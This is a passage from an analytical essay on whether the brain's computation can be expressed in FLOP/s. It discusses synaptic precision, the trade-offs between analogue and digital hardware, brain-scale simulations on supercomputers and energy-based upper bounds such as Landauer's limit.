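3. A typical neural signal is a train of spikes. It varies by degrees, as a continuous signal does, but it consists of separate spikes.
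4. It is therefore neither a continuous signal nor a string of digits, and neural computation is a kind of its own.

We can write a spike train as a string of digits, with 1 for each millisecond that contains a spike and 0 for each that doesn't, but this doesn't show that the neuron uses the spikes as digits. In *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021), Piccinini says that the rules of neural computation depend on the frequency and timing of the signals. In a digital chip, a voltage that settles slightly late still represents the same number, as long as it settles before the clock tick. Spikes have no such deadline, and one that arrives slightly late may have a slightly different effect.

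The first premise is easier to attack. If Maley is right, analogue computation doesn't need continuous signals. Some neurons fire faster the more a muscle stretches, so their firing rate represents the strain in the way his definition requires. The fact that the spikes are separate makes no difference, just as an hourglass measures time whether it contains sand or liquid. Broadening the definition of computation also looks suspicious if the brain is the only thing this adds.

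Maley's definition doesn't cover every neural signal either. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond most to an edge at one angle and less to edges tilted either way, so their firing rate doesn't steadily rise or fall with the angle. Maley says his definition applies to one-dimensional cases and might be extended. Until someone extends it, Piccinini and Bahar could be right about some neurons and Maley about others.

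None of these positions gives a forecaster a reason to change a FLOP/s estimate. Piccinini and Bahar conclude that neuroscience needs its own mathematical theory of computation, which is a claim about how to explain the brain. Maley separates the claim that brains literally compute from the weaker claim that computers can simulate them, which he says is true of virtually anything scientists study.

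### How noise limits precision

It would take infinitely many digits to write down a value that could be anything at all. But every real signal has noise, meaning random variation that makes nearby values impossible to tell apart. If the noise leaves L distinguishable levels, the number of usable bits is

bits = log₂ L

For example, if a voltage varies over a range of 16 millivolts and noise hides any difference smaller than one millivolt, the voltage has about 16 distinguishable levels, or 4 bits. Halving the noise doubles the number of levels to 32, which adds only one bit.

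Getting more precision from spike rates can be slow. Suppose a neuron fires at random moments, at an average rate of up to 100 spikes a second. The number of spikes in a given period typically varies by about its square root, so a count of 100 is often off by 10. If levels must be separated by twice this error, counting for one second distinguishes about ten rates, or 3.3 bits. One more bit requires counting for four seconds instead of one, or using four neurons that carry the same message independently. An animal often can't wait four seconds, so using more neurons is more plausible.

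### Twenty-six sizes of synapse

Bartol and colleagues estimated how many levels of strength a synapse can have by comparing pairs of synapses that the same axon had formed on the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair receive the same spikes and share the receiving neuron's history, so if experience sets their strength, they should end up equally strong. How much they differ therefore shows how imprecisely the brain sets synaptic strength.

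The group measured size instead of strength, because the two are closely correlated. A synapse on a larger spine head tends to have more receptors and more vesicles ready for release. They reconstructed a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus from electron microscope images of thin slices, and measured the 287 spines completely inside it. Two people measured each spine twice, with a median error of about 1%.

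This block contained ten suitable pairs, and tissue from two other rats provided seven more. In a typical pair, the standard deviation of the two head volumes was only 8.3% of their average, and small spines matched as closely as large ones. When one axon reached spines on different dendrites, the figure was 39%, no better than for spines paired at random. The group then worked out the number of levels:

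1. The largest spine heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest.
2. Treat each level as a bell curve whose standard deviation is 8.3% of its average. Space the levels so that an ideal observer could assign a spine to the right one of two neighbouring levels 69% of the time. Each level is then about 17% larger than the one below it.
3. The number of 17% steps in a 60-fold range is log 60 ÷ log 1.17, or about 26.
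4. log₂ 26 is about 4.7 bits.

The 69% threshold is common in perception research, but it means the observer would be wrong nearly a third of the time. Raising it to 76% lowers the result only to 23 levels, or 4.5 bits. The small sample is a bigger worry, since the calculation depends on a few pairs from one part of the hippocampus in three rats. Such pairs were also similar in size in a reconstruction of mouse cortex, which suggests that synapses elsewhere may be similarly precise.

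Bartol and colleagues treat 26 sizes as a minimum, because better measurements might show that the pairs match even more closely. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* treats the logarithm of the number of states as the maximum a synapse can store, because a network may not be able to recover all of it through spikes. Both can be true, since synapses may have more than 26 sizes while the brain retrieves fewer than 4.7 bits from each. A synapse's location can also store information. If a new synapse could grow in any of 1,000 places, its position could hold up to another 10 bits.

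The study's figure of 4.7 is a number of bits per synapse, but Sharma's *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* cites it as "4.7 distinguishable states per synapse", which would be only 2.2 bits. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 4.7 bits each comes to 59 to 590 terabytes, as much as the memory of 730 to 7,300 H100s. The misreading would cut this by about half, but it matters little for Sharma's own estimate of the brain's memory, which he gives only to the nearest power of ten.

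It would be a worse mistake to multiply 4.7 bits by the number of spikes. The size of a synapse may store that much, but a single spike doesn't transmit it. At a synapse with one release site, a spike either releases transmitter or doesn't, which conveys at most one bit. If the probability of release is p, then averaging out this randomness to within 8.3% takes

n = (1 − p) ÷ (p × 0.083²)

spikes. That is 145 spikes for a probability of 0.5 and 1,306 for 0.1. At one spike a second, this takes between 2.4 and 22 minutes. Bartol and colleagues propose that the synapse averages its own activity over such periods as it adjusts its size. They suggest an enzyme, CaMKII, that could do this because it responds to calcium signals accumulated over minutes to hours.

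### Why precise arithmetic is digital

Analogue circuits can use fewer resources than digital ones at a precision of four or five bits, though that is too imprecise for keeping a bank's accounts. In 1998 Sarpeshkar compared the two and concluded that the most efficient computers would combine them. Sarpeshkar (2014) extended the analysis to living cells in *Analog synthetic biology*, using the example of a yeast cell engineered to add two numbers.

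To add two numbers, an analogue cell can represent each by the amount of a different protein. Each protein controls a gene, and both genes make the same third protein, whose amount is the sum. This takes two genetic parts, however precise the answer has to be. A digital cell represents each bit by a protein that is either abundant or scarce, and needs logic gates to combine the bits. By Sarpeshkar's count, adding two N-bit numbers this way takes 17N − 7 protein signals, which is 61 for 4 bits and 129 for 8.

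The analogue method loses its advantage as the required precision rises. Fluctuations in the number of molecules limit its precision, and each extra bit requires halving the relative noise, which takes about four times as many molecules. The digital adder needs only 17 more signals per extra bit. In Sarpeshkar's calculation, the analogue cell uses fewer molecules up to nearly 8 bits and less power up to nearly 10. The crossover depends on his assumptions. If a digital 1 takes 2,000 molecules instead of 20,000, digital addition starts to use less power at about 7 bits.

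The same happens in electronics. According to *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference* (Murmann, 2021), analogue multiply-accumulates can typically be more efficient than digital ones below about 8 bits. When heat causes most of the noise, each extra bit of analogue precision requires capacitors four times as large, which take four times the energy to charge. Going from 8 to 16 bits would therefore multiply the energy by 4⁸, or about 65,000, while a digital multiplier would need only about four times as many transistors.

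A synapse's 4.7 bits would put it on the analogue side of both crossovers. Neither crossover applies directly to neurons, but the result is consistent with Sarpeshkar's view that the brain is probably a hybrid. Neurons add their inputs as graded currents, which is efficient but noisy, and the noise builds up if graded signals pass through many stages. Digital gates avoid this buildup because each one outputs a clean 0 or 1. A spike does something similar for a neuron, since it reaches the end of a long axon at full strength.

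A hybrid can also be precise even if its parts are not. Sarpeshkar describes an experimental chip that adds 16-bit numbers with four interacting analogue units, each precise to only 4 bits. Similarly, a brain could represent a quantity precisely by spreading it over many imprecise neurons.

### AI chips at 8 and 4 bits

AI chips have also moved to low precision but remain digital. Neural networks tolerate small errors, especially if engineers add noise during training. Murmann reported in 2021 that trained networks could run on numbers of 4 bits or fewer, but training tended to need at least 8-bit floating point.

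Chip makers have since reduced precision further. Sharma lists 8-bit and 4-bit speeds for running trained networks on NVIDIA's 2024 B200 chip, and a 4-bit training speed for its 2026 Rubin chip. He gives Rubin's 4-bit speed as about 50,000 teraFLOPS, more than ten times its dense 16-bit speed, though the 4-bit figure assumes sparsity. These are the manufacturer's maximum speeds, so they don't measure how well a network trained at 4 bits performs.

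A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, fewer than the 26 synapse sizes that Bartol and colleagues found. Digital hardware therefore need not store weights far more precisely than synapses do, although chips usually keep running totals at higher precision. Since a chip's speed depends on the precision of its arithmetic, anyone who equates a synaptic event with one FLOP should also specify the FLOP's precision.

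Murmann points out that digital AI chips use most of their energy to fetch and move data, so reducing the energy used for arithmetic saves little by itself. His crossover is therefore not enough to show that AI chips ought to be analogue by now. Analogue designs can also reduce data movement, but they have to convert their results back into digital form. For networks with one-bit weights, he finds that digital designs can get close to the efficiency of analogue ones.

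### Can a digital machine match an analogue brain?

A digital program can represent a neuron's graded voltage with an error much smaller than the noise already in it. Some error is unavoidable, because the voltage has infinitely many possible values and a digital number has finitely many. Suppose the program rounds the voltage to steps as large as the standard deviation of its noise. Rounding adds an error of about 29% of a step. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total noise rises by only 4%. One more bit halves the steps, and the noise then rises by only 1%. A neuron that works reliably despite its own noise is unlikely to fail because of 1% more.

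A finite number of samples a second is also enough to capture a neuron's voltage as closely as the noise allows, because the membrane takes time to charge and so the voltage can't change arbitrarily fast. Analogue signalling alone therefore can't stop a digital machine from doing what a neuron does, although working out each new value could still take a lot of computation.

However, analogue signalling means there is no natural match between the brain's operations and a computer's. When currents from 1,000 synapses merge in a dendrite, they add up continuously. A program that recalculates the total every millisecond does about a million additions a second, and one that recalculates it every tenth of a millisecond does ten million. Neither number corresponds to anything in the dendrite, because the programmer chose the time step to get the accuracy they wanted. On a chip, by contrast, the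 designers decided what counts as an operation. This is a good reason to ask how many operations would be enough, as Carlsmith does, and to doubt any claim that a synaptic event simply is one operation.

### Chaos and timing

Chaos might seem to support the objection. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow into large ones, so if the brain is chaotic, even a very small rounding error would eventually cause different neurons to fire in a simulation than in the brain. If, for illustration, differences doubled every 10 milliseconds, each extra bit of precision would keep the simulation accurate for only 10 milliseconds longer, and ten more seconds would take 1,000 extra bits.

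But the brain's own noise would have the same effect. A synapse that fails to release transmitter is a far larger disturbance than a rounding error in the fifth decimal place. If we could put a chaotic brain back into exactly the same state and run it again, different neurons would soon fire. People can still add up a bill or recognise a friend, so these abilities can't depend on one exact sequence of spikes. A program only has to behave in one of the ways the brain might have. Similarly, climate models can estimate how wet a month will usually be in ten years' time, even though they can't predict whether it will rain on a given day.

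Chaos would be a serious problem for anyone trying to predict exactly what a particular person will think next. It would also matter if a simplified model produced the wrong range of behaviour, which researchers would have to test for.

Timing raises a more practical difficulty. The auditory system locates sounds partly by comparing when they reach each ear, and a program that updates its neurons once a millisecond would miss the difference, which is less than a millisecond. Shorter steps would take more computation, but a program can instead store the time of each spike as a number. A 32-bit number can divide a second into about four billion parts, each about a quarter of a nanosecond long. The program still has to calculate when each neuron fires, which may take more computation if the time has to be very precise.

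*Neuronal Spike Generation Mechanism as an Oversampling, Noise-shaping A-to-D converter* explores the hypothesis that a neuron turns its graded input current into spikes much as an electronic converter turns an analogue signal into a digital one. Such a converter has to sample faster than its input varies. The abstract cites experimental evidence that the timing of the spike mechanism is about ten times finer than that of the fastest variations that get through the dendrites. If so, a simulation needs finer timing than the input current alone would suggest, but not unlimited precision.

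Precise timing also lets a spike carry more than one bit. If a neuron fires once in a second and the receiving neuron can detect the spike's timing to the nearest millisecond, that timing has 1,000 possible values and so carries about 10 bits. Kish, Granqvist and colleagues (2014), in *Brain*, suggest that one spike might carry orders of magnitude more than a single bit. They propose that the brain computes with random spike trains, which neurons tell apart by detecting spikes that coincide. This is a minority view, and the paper supports it with circuit designs and general comparisons with computers, not recordings from neurons.

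Freitas's estimate allowed one bit per signal, so if each spike carries 10 bits, the estimate undercounts the information by a factor of ten. That doesn't make the brain's computation ten times larger, because multiplying two numbers on a chip counts as one operation whether they are 4-bit or 16-bit.

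## What does the difference in speed change?

An H100's clock ticks about 1.8 million times in a millisecond, which is a short time for a neuron. People who compare brains with computers often round this to a factor of a million. This difference in speed would mean that a synapse does about a millionth of the work of a transistor only if both machines had the same number of parts and those parts were equally busy.

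| | Brain | Chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One signal | Spike, about 1 millisecond | Transistor switching, a few trillionths of a second |
| Signals per second | Usually a few per axon, several hundred at most | 1.8 billion clock ticks on an H100 |
| Delay in passing a signal on | About 0.5 to 1 millisecond at a chemical synapse | About ten trillionths of a second at a logic gate |
| Speed along the wiring | 0.5 to 2 metres a second in thin axons, up to about 100 in thick insulated ones | Roughly 10 million metres a second |

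The firing rates come from Scientific American's *How Nerve Cells Communicate*. The other figures for neurons are textbook values, and those for gates and wires are typical of modern chips rather than specific to the H100. A chip's clock is much slower than its transistors because a signal may have to pass through dozens of gates between ticks.

Distance adds further delays. An H100 is nearly three centimetres across, so a signal needs about five ticks to cross it. A spike that travels ten centimetres at ten metres a second takes ten milliseconds, or ten times its own duration. Delays between separate computers are much longer relative to a tick. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *CerebroSim* that a message takes 1.07 microseconds to travel one hop through the network of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. An H100 would tick about 1,900 times during that hop. Relative to the speed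 of its parts, a supercomputer is therefore far more spread out than a brain, and this is a bigger problem for brain simulations than slow arithmetic.

### Few fast parts, many slow ones

At its rated speed, the H100 performs about 275,000 multiply-accumulates per tick. A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, each receiving one spike a second, has 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second. If each event counts as one multiply-accumulate, the totals are:

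H100: 275,000 × 1.8 × 10⁹ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁴ per second

Brain: 10¹⁴ × 1 = 10¹⁴ per second

Each of the chip's multiply-accumulate units performs 1.8 billion times as many operations per second as a synapse, but the brain has 360 million times as many synapses as the chip has units. These differences nearly cancel, so the chip performs five times as many operations per second as the brain in total. With 10¹⁵ synapses, the brain would perform twice as many as the chip.

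The familiar ratio of a million compares the shortest step each machine can take. It doesn't appear in this calculation because a synapse is idle most of the time, between spikes. A chip can therefore use the same circuit for millions of synapses in turn, if it can fetch each synapse's weight in time.

### The hundred-step argument

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used the slowness of neurons to argue about how the brain must work. *Computing with structured connectionist networks* gives a version of the argument. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. Since neurons take a few milliseconds over each basic step, the brain must do these tasks in about a hundred sequential steps, while AI programs of the time needed millions.

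This is a good argument against the idea that the brain recognises a picture by running a long list of instructions, as those programs did. A hundred steps are enough only if a great many neurons work at once during each step. The short time also limits how neurons can represent numbers during a fast task. There isn't time to count many spikes from one neuron, so the next neuron has to respond to a few spikes from many neurons, or to the timing of the spikes.

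But a small number of steps can still involve a lot of computation. At one spike a second per synapse, half a second contains 5 × 10¹³ synaptic events. A processor that handled them one at a time, at one per nanosecond, would take almost 14 hours. The H100's arithmetic circuits could process them in a tenth of a second if they didn't have to wait for the weights to arrive from memory.

The argument also does not show that only a brain-like machine can do these tasks, because a computer can work through a wide step piece by piece before it starts the next. Modern neural networks are organised as a series of such steps, called layers. A well-known image-recognition network from 2015 has 152 layers, which is close to Feldman and Ballard's limit, though the chip that runs it takes far more than 152 clock ticks.

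The figure of a hundred is approximate. Neurons have no shared clock, and one that is already near its threshold can fire soon after an input arrives, so signals may travel around a loop of neighbouring neurons within about 20 milliseconds. The limit also applies only to quick tasks. Someone who works on a problem for an hour has time for 720,000 steps of five milliseconds each.

### Holding 10¹⁴ weights

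Suppose we want to run a network with as many weights as a brain on H100s. It has 10¹⁴ synapses, stores each weight in one byte, and reads each weight once a second to do one multiply-accumulate. The number of chips depends on which resource runs out:

- For arithmetic, it needs 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That is about a fifth of what one H100 can do, so one chip is enough.
- For bandwidth, it has to read 10¹⁴ bytes a second. At 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second per chip, that takes 30 chips.
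- For storage, it has to hold 10¹⁴ bytes. At 8 × 10¹⁰ bytes per chip, that takes 1,250 chips.

The machine needs 1,250 chips, because that is the largest of the three numbers. An estimate based on FLOP/s alone would have been one chip. On Rubin, NVIDIA's newer design, the bandwidth would require about five chips and the storage about 350.

Running the network more slowly reduces the arithmetic and bandwidth needed, but not the storage. At a tenth of the speed, three H100s could read the weights fast enough, but it would still take 1,250 to hold them. Working together, those 1,250 have enough bandwidth to read every weight about 40 times a second and can do about 6,000 multiply-accumulates per weight per second. Running a single brain's network would leave nearly all of that arithmetic capacity idle, whereas an AI company can use it by serving many people at once, so that each weight it fetches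 is used in many multiplications.

One byte is enough to record which of the 26 sizes found by Bartol and colleagues a synapse has, but it leaves no room to record which neuron the synapse connects to. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, or nearly five bytes, and a simulation usually stores a delay for each connection too. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) fitted 2.53 billion synapses on each graphics chip with 64 GB of memory, so each synapse took up at most 25 bytes. At 25 bytes per synapse, the brain-sized network would need about 31,000 H100s. An ordinary AI network avoids most of this overhead because its connections follow a regular pattern.

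How often neurons fire changes only the bandwidth needed. If the average synapse receives one spike every ten seconds, a program that reads a weight only when a spike arrives needs the bandwidth of three chips. A program that reads every weight once a millisecond needs the bandwidth of 30,000 chips.

Skipping the idle synapses leaves the remaining reads scattered, but memory works best when a program reads long runs of neighbouring bytes. In this example each neuron has about 1,200 outgoing synapses, and if these are spread at random over 1,250 chips, a spike needs only about one weight from each chip. If every read fetches at least 32 bytes, 31 of them are wasted, and the network needs the bandwidth of about 960 chips instead of 30. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the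 same problem in real simulations. Processor cores spend most of their time waiting for data, and the waiting is worst when each core holds only a few of a neuron's targets.

### Counting messages instead of arithmetic

If moving data is the hard part, it may make more sense to compare brains and computers by how fast they move it. AI Impacts did this with traversed edges per second (TEPS). The benchmark gives a computer a large random graph, a set of points joined by links, or edges. The computer starts from one point and searches outwards until it has followed all the links it can reach. Its score is the number of links it follows per second.

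AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* measures the brain in traversed edges per second (TEPS). It treats each neuron as a point and each synapse as a link, so the measure counts synaptic events. Its estimate for the brain is 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The best computer in 2014, IBM's Sequoia supercomputer, reached 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, so on this measure the brain was between about equal to Sequoia and 30 times as powerful. AI Impacts estimated that matching the brain's performance would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, expected this to fall to $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years if prices dropped tenfold every four years.

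The weak step is assuming that following a link does the same job as sending a spike through a synapse. The search only has to reach the point at the other end of the link. It doesn't apply a weight, and its result doesn't depend on the millisecond in which the message arrives. AI Impacts acknowledges that a spike might carry more information than a followed link. One of its researchers guessed that this would change the estimate by less than a factor of two, partly because doubling the number of distinguishable arrival times adds only one bit. The guess may be right about the information in the signal, but it leaves out what the receiving neuron does with that information.

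The graphs also differ. Points in the benchmark have 32 links on average, while AI Impacts estimates that a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400, counting incoming and outgoing ones. However, random links are especially hard for a computer to follow, whereas many of the brain's connections are short, so a program could keep neighbouring neurons on the same chip.

Converting TEPS at about 500 FLOP/s each is also a problem because the ratio depends on the computer's design. Sequoia's ratio was nearer 900, since its peak speed was about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. If engineers doubled a supercomputer's arithmetic circuits and left its network alone, the ratio would nearly double, and so would the estimate for the brain, even though the brain hadn't changed. TEPS is more useful unconverted. AI Impacts suggests treating it as a minimum for the communication needed to simulate a brain's connections and spikes, which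 doesn't require converting synapses to FLOPs.

### Simulations as large as a brain

In 2012 IBM researchers also used Sequoia to simulate 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses, about as many synapses as a human brain has. Each simulated second took 1,542 seconds. The simulated neurons were very simple and followed the design of a chip that IBM was developing. The network had several times as many neurons as a human brain, but each had only about 260 synapses, far fewer than neurons in the brain have.

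We can use this run to check the TEPS estimate. If every synapse received one spike a second, Sequoia had to deliver 137 trillion spikes for each simulated second. At its benchmark speed that would take six seconds, but it actually took about 260 times as long. At ten spikes a second it would take a minute, still only 1/26 of the actual time. Some of the difference comes from updating the neurons, which the TEPS figure leaves out. Updating 530 billion neurons every millisecond takes 5.3 × 10¹⁴ updates per simulated second.

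GeekWire (2025) reports on a more recent simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The researchers divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments but did not include plasticity or neuromodulators. Each second of simulated activity took at most 32 seconds to compute. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the researchers, said that simulations this detailed are often thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller.

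Golosio and colleagues simulated 32 areas of a macaque's visual cortex with 24.2 billion synapses, almost as many as in the mouse simulation, but with neurons that have no compartments. Their model ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 graphics chips. The mouse simulation ran half as fast on most of Fugaku's 158,000 or so computers. Based on the machines' peak speeds, it used very roughly 2,000 times as much computing capacity per simulated second. The compartments can explain this difference, which is far too large to come from the number of synapses.

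The largest simulation reported in 2026, by Feng and colleagues, has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses and used 18,432 of LineShine's computers. They divided the brain into small blocks and used brain scans to set how many neurons each block has and how strongly the blocks connect. Inside a block, the neurons are simple threshold models without compartments, and the weights never change.

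| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Detail | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM on Sequoia, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Simple neurons | 1,542 times slower than real time |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | Nearly 10 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments per neuron | Up to 32 times slower |
| Macaque visual areas, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | Simple neurons | About 15 times slower |
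| Human brain on LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Simple neurons, fixed synapses | Not reported |

Feng and colleagues give the computing time, just under 50 minutes, but not how much brain activity it covered. The simulation sustained 24 petaFLOPS, about 1% of the peak speed of the computers they used, and they describe the delivery of spikes as limited mainly by memory. A typical spike message was only 357 bytes long, while the computers' network needs messages of several thousand bytes to approach full speed. The researchers addressed this by grouping messages and by using the delays in the model's axons. A spike that won't arrive for several simulated steps can travel through the network while the processors compute something else.

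Like Izhikevich, they saved memory by not storing the synapses. The program draws each neuron's connections from a random number generator. When the neuron fires, the program restarts the generator from the same seed and gets the same connections. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the usual amount. The method works because the connections are random and fixed. A seed can't reproduce a weight that has changed with experience, so a simulated brain that learned would have to store its weights.

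The largest network that Golosio and colleagues ran had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, on 1,024 chips of a supercomputer, and they extrapolated from it to the human cortex. Some press reports have claimed more than the simulations achieved. Tangermann writes in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that a team had scaled up a network to match the human cortex on a different supercomputer, Germany's JUPITER. Tangermann also quotes the physicist Thomas Nowotny, who says that even with simulations of the right size, "we can't make simulations of the brain".

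### Hardware that keeps up

Some machines run model neurons in real time, but with far fewer synapses than the brain has. Neurogrid, which a Stanford group described in 2014, has a million neurons and billions of synaptic connections on 16 chips. Its neurons are analogue circuits whose voltages rise and fall at about the same rate as those of real neurons. It runs in real time because the circuits all work at once, as neurons do, and no processor has to update them in turn.

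Giving every synapse its own circuit takes up a lot of chip area. Schöfmann and colleagues point out that one chip of the analogue BrainScaleS-2 system has 131,072 synapses. A standard test network representing one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, would need over 2,000 such chips. At the same density, 10¹⁴ synapses would need more than 700 million chips.

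SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic system from the University of Manchester, uses many small digital processors. Its designers meant it to run in real time with steps of one millisecond. When researchers ran a test network in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, it ran 20 times slower than real time. In 2019 another group reached real time by dividing the work on synapses differently among the processors.

Schöfmann and colleagues have run this network the fastest so far, at 22.7 times real time. They used four IPUs, commercial AI chips from the British company Graphcore that put a little fast memory beside each of their many cores, so no weight has to come from a separate memory chip. The network needs at least four of these chips to fit. At 75 million synapses per chip, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would need 1.3 million chips. Using eight chips doubled the arithmetic capacity but reduced the best speed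 to 15.6 times real time, because the spikes had further to travel.

Researchers want simulations that run faster than real time mainly to study learning. At Sequoia's speed in 2012, simulating one day would have taken more than four years. At 22.7 times real time, it takes about an hour, and Schöfmann and colleagues say modellers are aiming for 100 times real time.

### What a slowdown says about the conversion

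It is tempting to work out the value of a synapse from these results. If a supercomputer runs a brain-sized network 1,542 times too slowly, perhaps the brain is 1,542 times as powerful as the supercomputer. For Sequoia, at one spike a second per synapse, that would make each synaptic event worth

2 × 10¹⁶ × 1,542 ÷ (1.37 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 225,000 FLOPs

The same calculation gives a different result for the IPU run. The test network produced about 222.6 million spikes in 15 simulated minutes, and each spike went to 3,880 synapses on average. That is 9.6 × 10⁸ synaptic events per simulated second, or 2.2 × 10¹⁰ per second of computing time. Graphcore rates four of the chips at 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so each event took up about 64,000 FLOPs of capacity.

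Neither figure describes a synapse. In the IPU simulation, a synaptic event consists of looking up a weight and adding it to a total. That is one FLOP, because the programmers decided it should be. The other 63,999 are capacity that went unused while the chips moved data, or that went on updating the neurons. The same network has also run at very different speeds on other hardware:

| Hardware | Speed on the same test network |
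| --- | --- |
| SpiNNaker, 2019 | Real time |
| Two computers with ordinary processors, 2022 | 1.9 times real time |
| One consumer graphics card, 2023 | 3.7 times real time |
| 35 boards of reprogrammable chips, 2023 | 20 times real time |
| Four IPUs, 2026 | 22.7 times real time |

Since the synapses are the same in every row, the speed shows how well each machine suits the network, not how many operations are equivalent to a synapse. The mouse simulation has a similar problem. Feng and colleagues cite an estimate of 7.3 petaFLOPS for the arithmetic it actually performed, or about nine million FLOPs per synapse per simulated second. Nearly all of that comes from modeling hundreds of compartments in each neuron, and the simulation doesn't test whether the brain's abilities depend on those compartments.

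A simulation could still set an upper limit on the FLOP/s needed for the brain's tasks. If a simulation could do what a brain does, its speed in FLOP/s multiplied by its slowdown would be enough, in Carlsmith's sense, assuming that a larger machine could run it at full speed. None of these comes close to doing what a brain does. Most have fixed synapses, and Arkhipov himself warns that running a brain model on a supercomputer doesn't make it "complete or accurate". The simulations do show that 100 trillion simple synapses fit on a machine that exists in 2026, and that storing the connections and delivering the spikes is much harder than the arithmetic.

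## Can energy use show what a synaptic event is worth?

Energy use sets an upper limit on how many FLOPs to count per synaptic event, because physics fixes a minimum energy for some operations, but it is of limited help beyond that. A brain runs on about 20 watts and an H100 on up to 700, and we can measure both numbers without deciding what a synapse does. But efficiency means useful work per joule, so anyone who calls the brain more efficient than a chip has already decided how much work a synaptic event does.

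### The minimum cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit always releases some heat. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. That makes the computer more orderly, and the second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow a gain in order unless the surroundings become at least as much more disordered, which happens when they absorb heat. The minimum is

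E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 K, this gives

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.69 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

A watt is a joule per second, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

These figures come from Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. Twenty watts is the top of the usual 10 to 20 watt range, and by loose estimates 40% of the brain's energy goes to things other than signalling, so the true ceiling is probably a few times lower.

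Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, gives a higher ceiling of 1.6 × 10²² because he puts the minimum at 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The formula gives this minimum if you use the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural one, so it is probably a slip. The difference changes the ceiling by a factor of only about two.

### From erased bits to FLOP/s

An ordinary FLOP on 8-bit numbers turns two inputs into one output, so it erases at least 8 bits unless the circuit keeps a copy of its inputs. If the brain worked this way, it could do at most 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Real multipliers also erase bits at intermediate steps. Carlsmith cites an analysis in which current digital designs erase at least 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers, or 512 bits for 8-bit numbers, which lowers the limit to about 10¹⁹ multiplications a second.

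This limit rules out the most extreme reading of the experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues. If every neuron performed the arithmetic of their seven-layer network, a brain would do 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. At 8-bit precision, it would have to erase at least 1.6 × 10²² bits a second, more than twice what 20 watts allows. The limit doesn't exclude the smaller ELM neuron, which implies 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and leaves nearly 7,000 erasures for each FLOP. It also doesn't help to choose between estimates in Carlsmith's main range, since even the top of that range leaves 70,000 erasures for each FLOP.

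The brain may not do anything like a FLOP, though, in which case the step from bits to FLOP/s can fail. Carlsmith extends his bridge analogy to explain why. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the old bridge used no more than 100,000 pounds. If the old bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to replace it. But if it is steel, the builders may have used hardly any mortar, and you can't work out from the amount how many bricks a replacement would need.

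A computer can, in theory, do useful work without erasing bits. If it multiplies 5 by 3 and keeps the 5 along with the 15, it can recover the 3, so no information is lost and Landauer's minimum doesn't apply. This is called reversible computing, and it takes some extra memory and time, but apparently not much. To get a bound on FLOP/s, Carlsmith must therefore also claim that a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to capture what matters about that operation.

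Both seem plausible. Jess Riedel, a physicist Carlsmith consulted, pointed out that someone dodging a rock has to reduce the trillions of photons reaching the eye to a choice between left and right, which discards nearly all the information. Reversible computing also requires parts that waste almost no energy, and neurons waste a lot. A typical spike in the cortex releases 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ times kT. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel calls it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit. David Wolpert, another physicist, expects estimates based on the limit to substantially overstate the brain's computation. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he says that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon, but adds that some biological processes, such as protein assembly,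 are very efficient.

Carlsmith concludes that the brain's tasks are very unlikely to require more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, and suspects that 10²⁰ would be more than enough. He admits that the arguments he finds most persuasive hardly use Landauer's principle. One of them, from Paul Christiano, concerns ATP, the molecule that supplies most of a cell's energy. A brain can use at most about 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules a second. Christiano was very confident that it would need at least ten of them to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which gives a ceiling of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. But the figure of ten molecules per FLOP is a judgement about how biological activity converts into computer operations.

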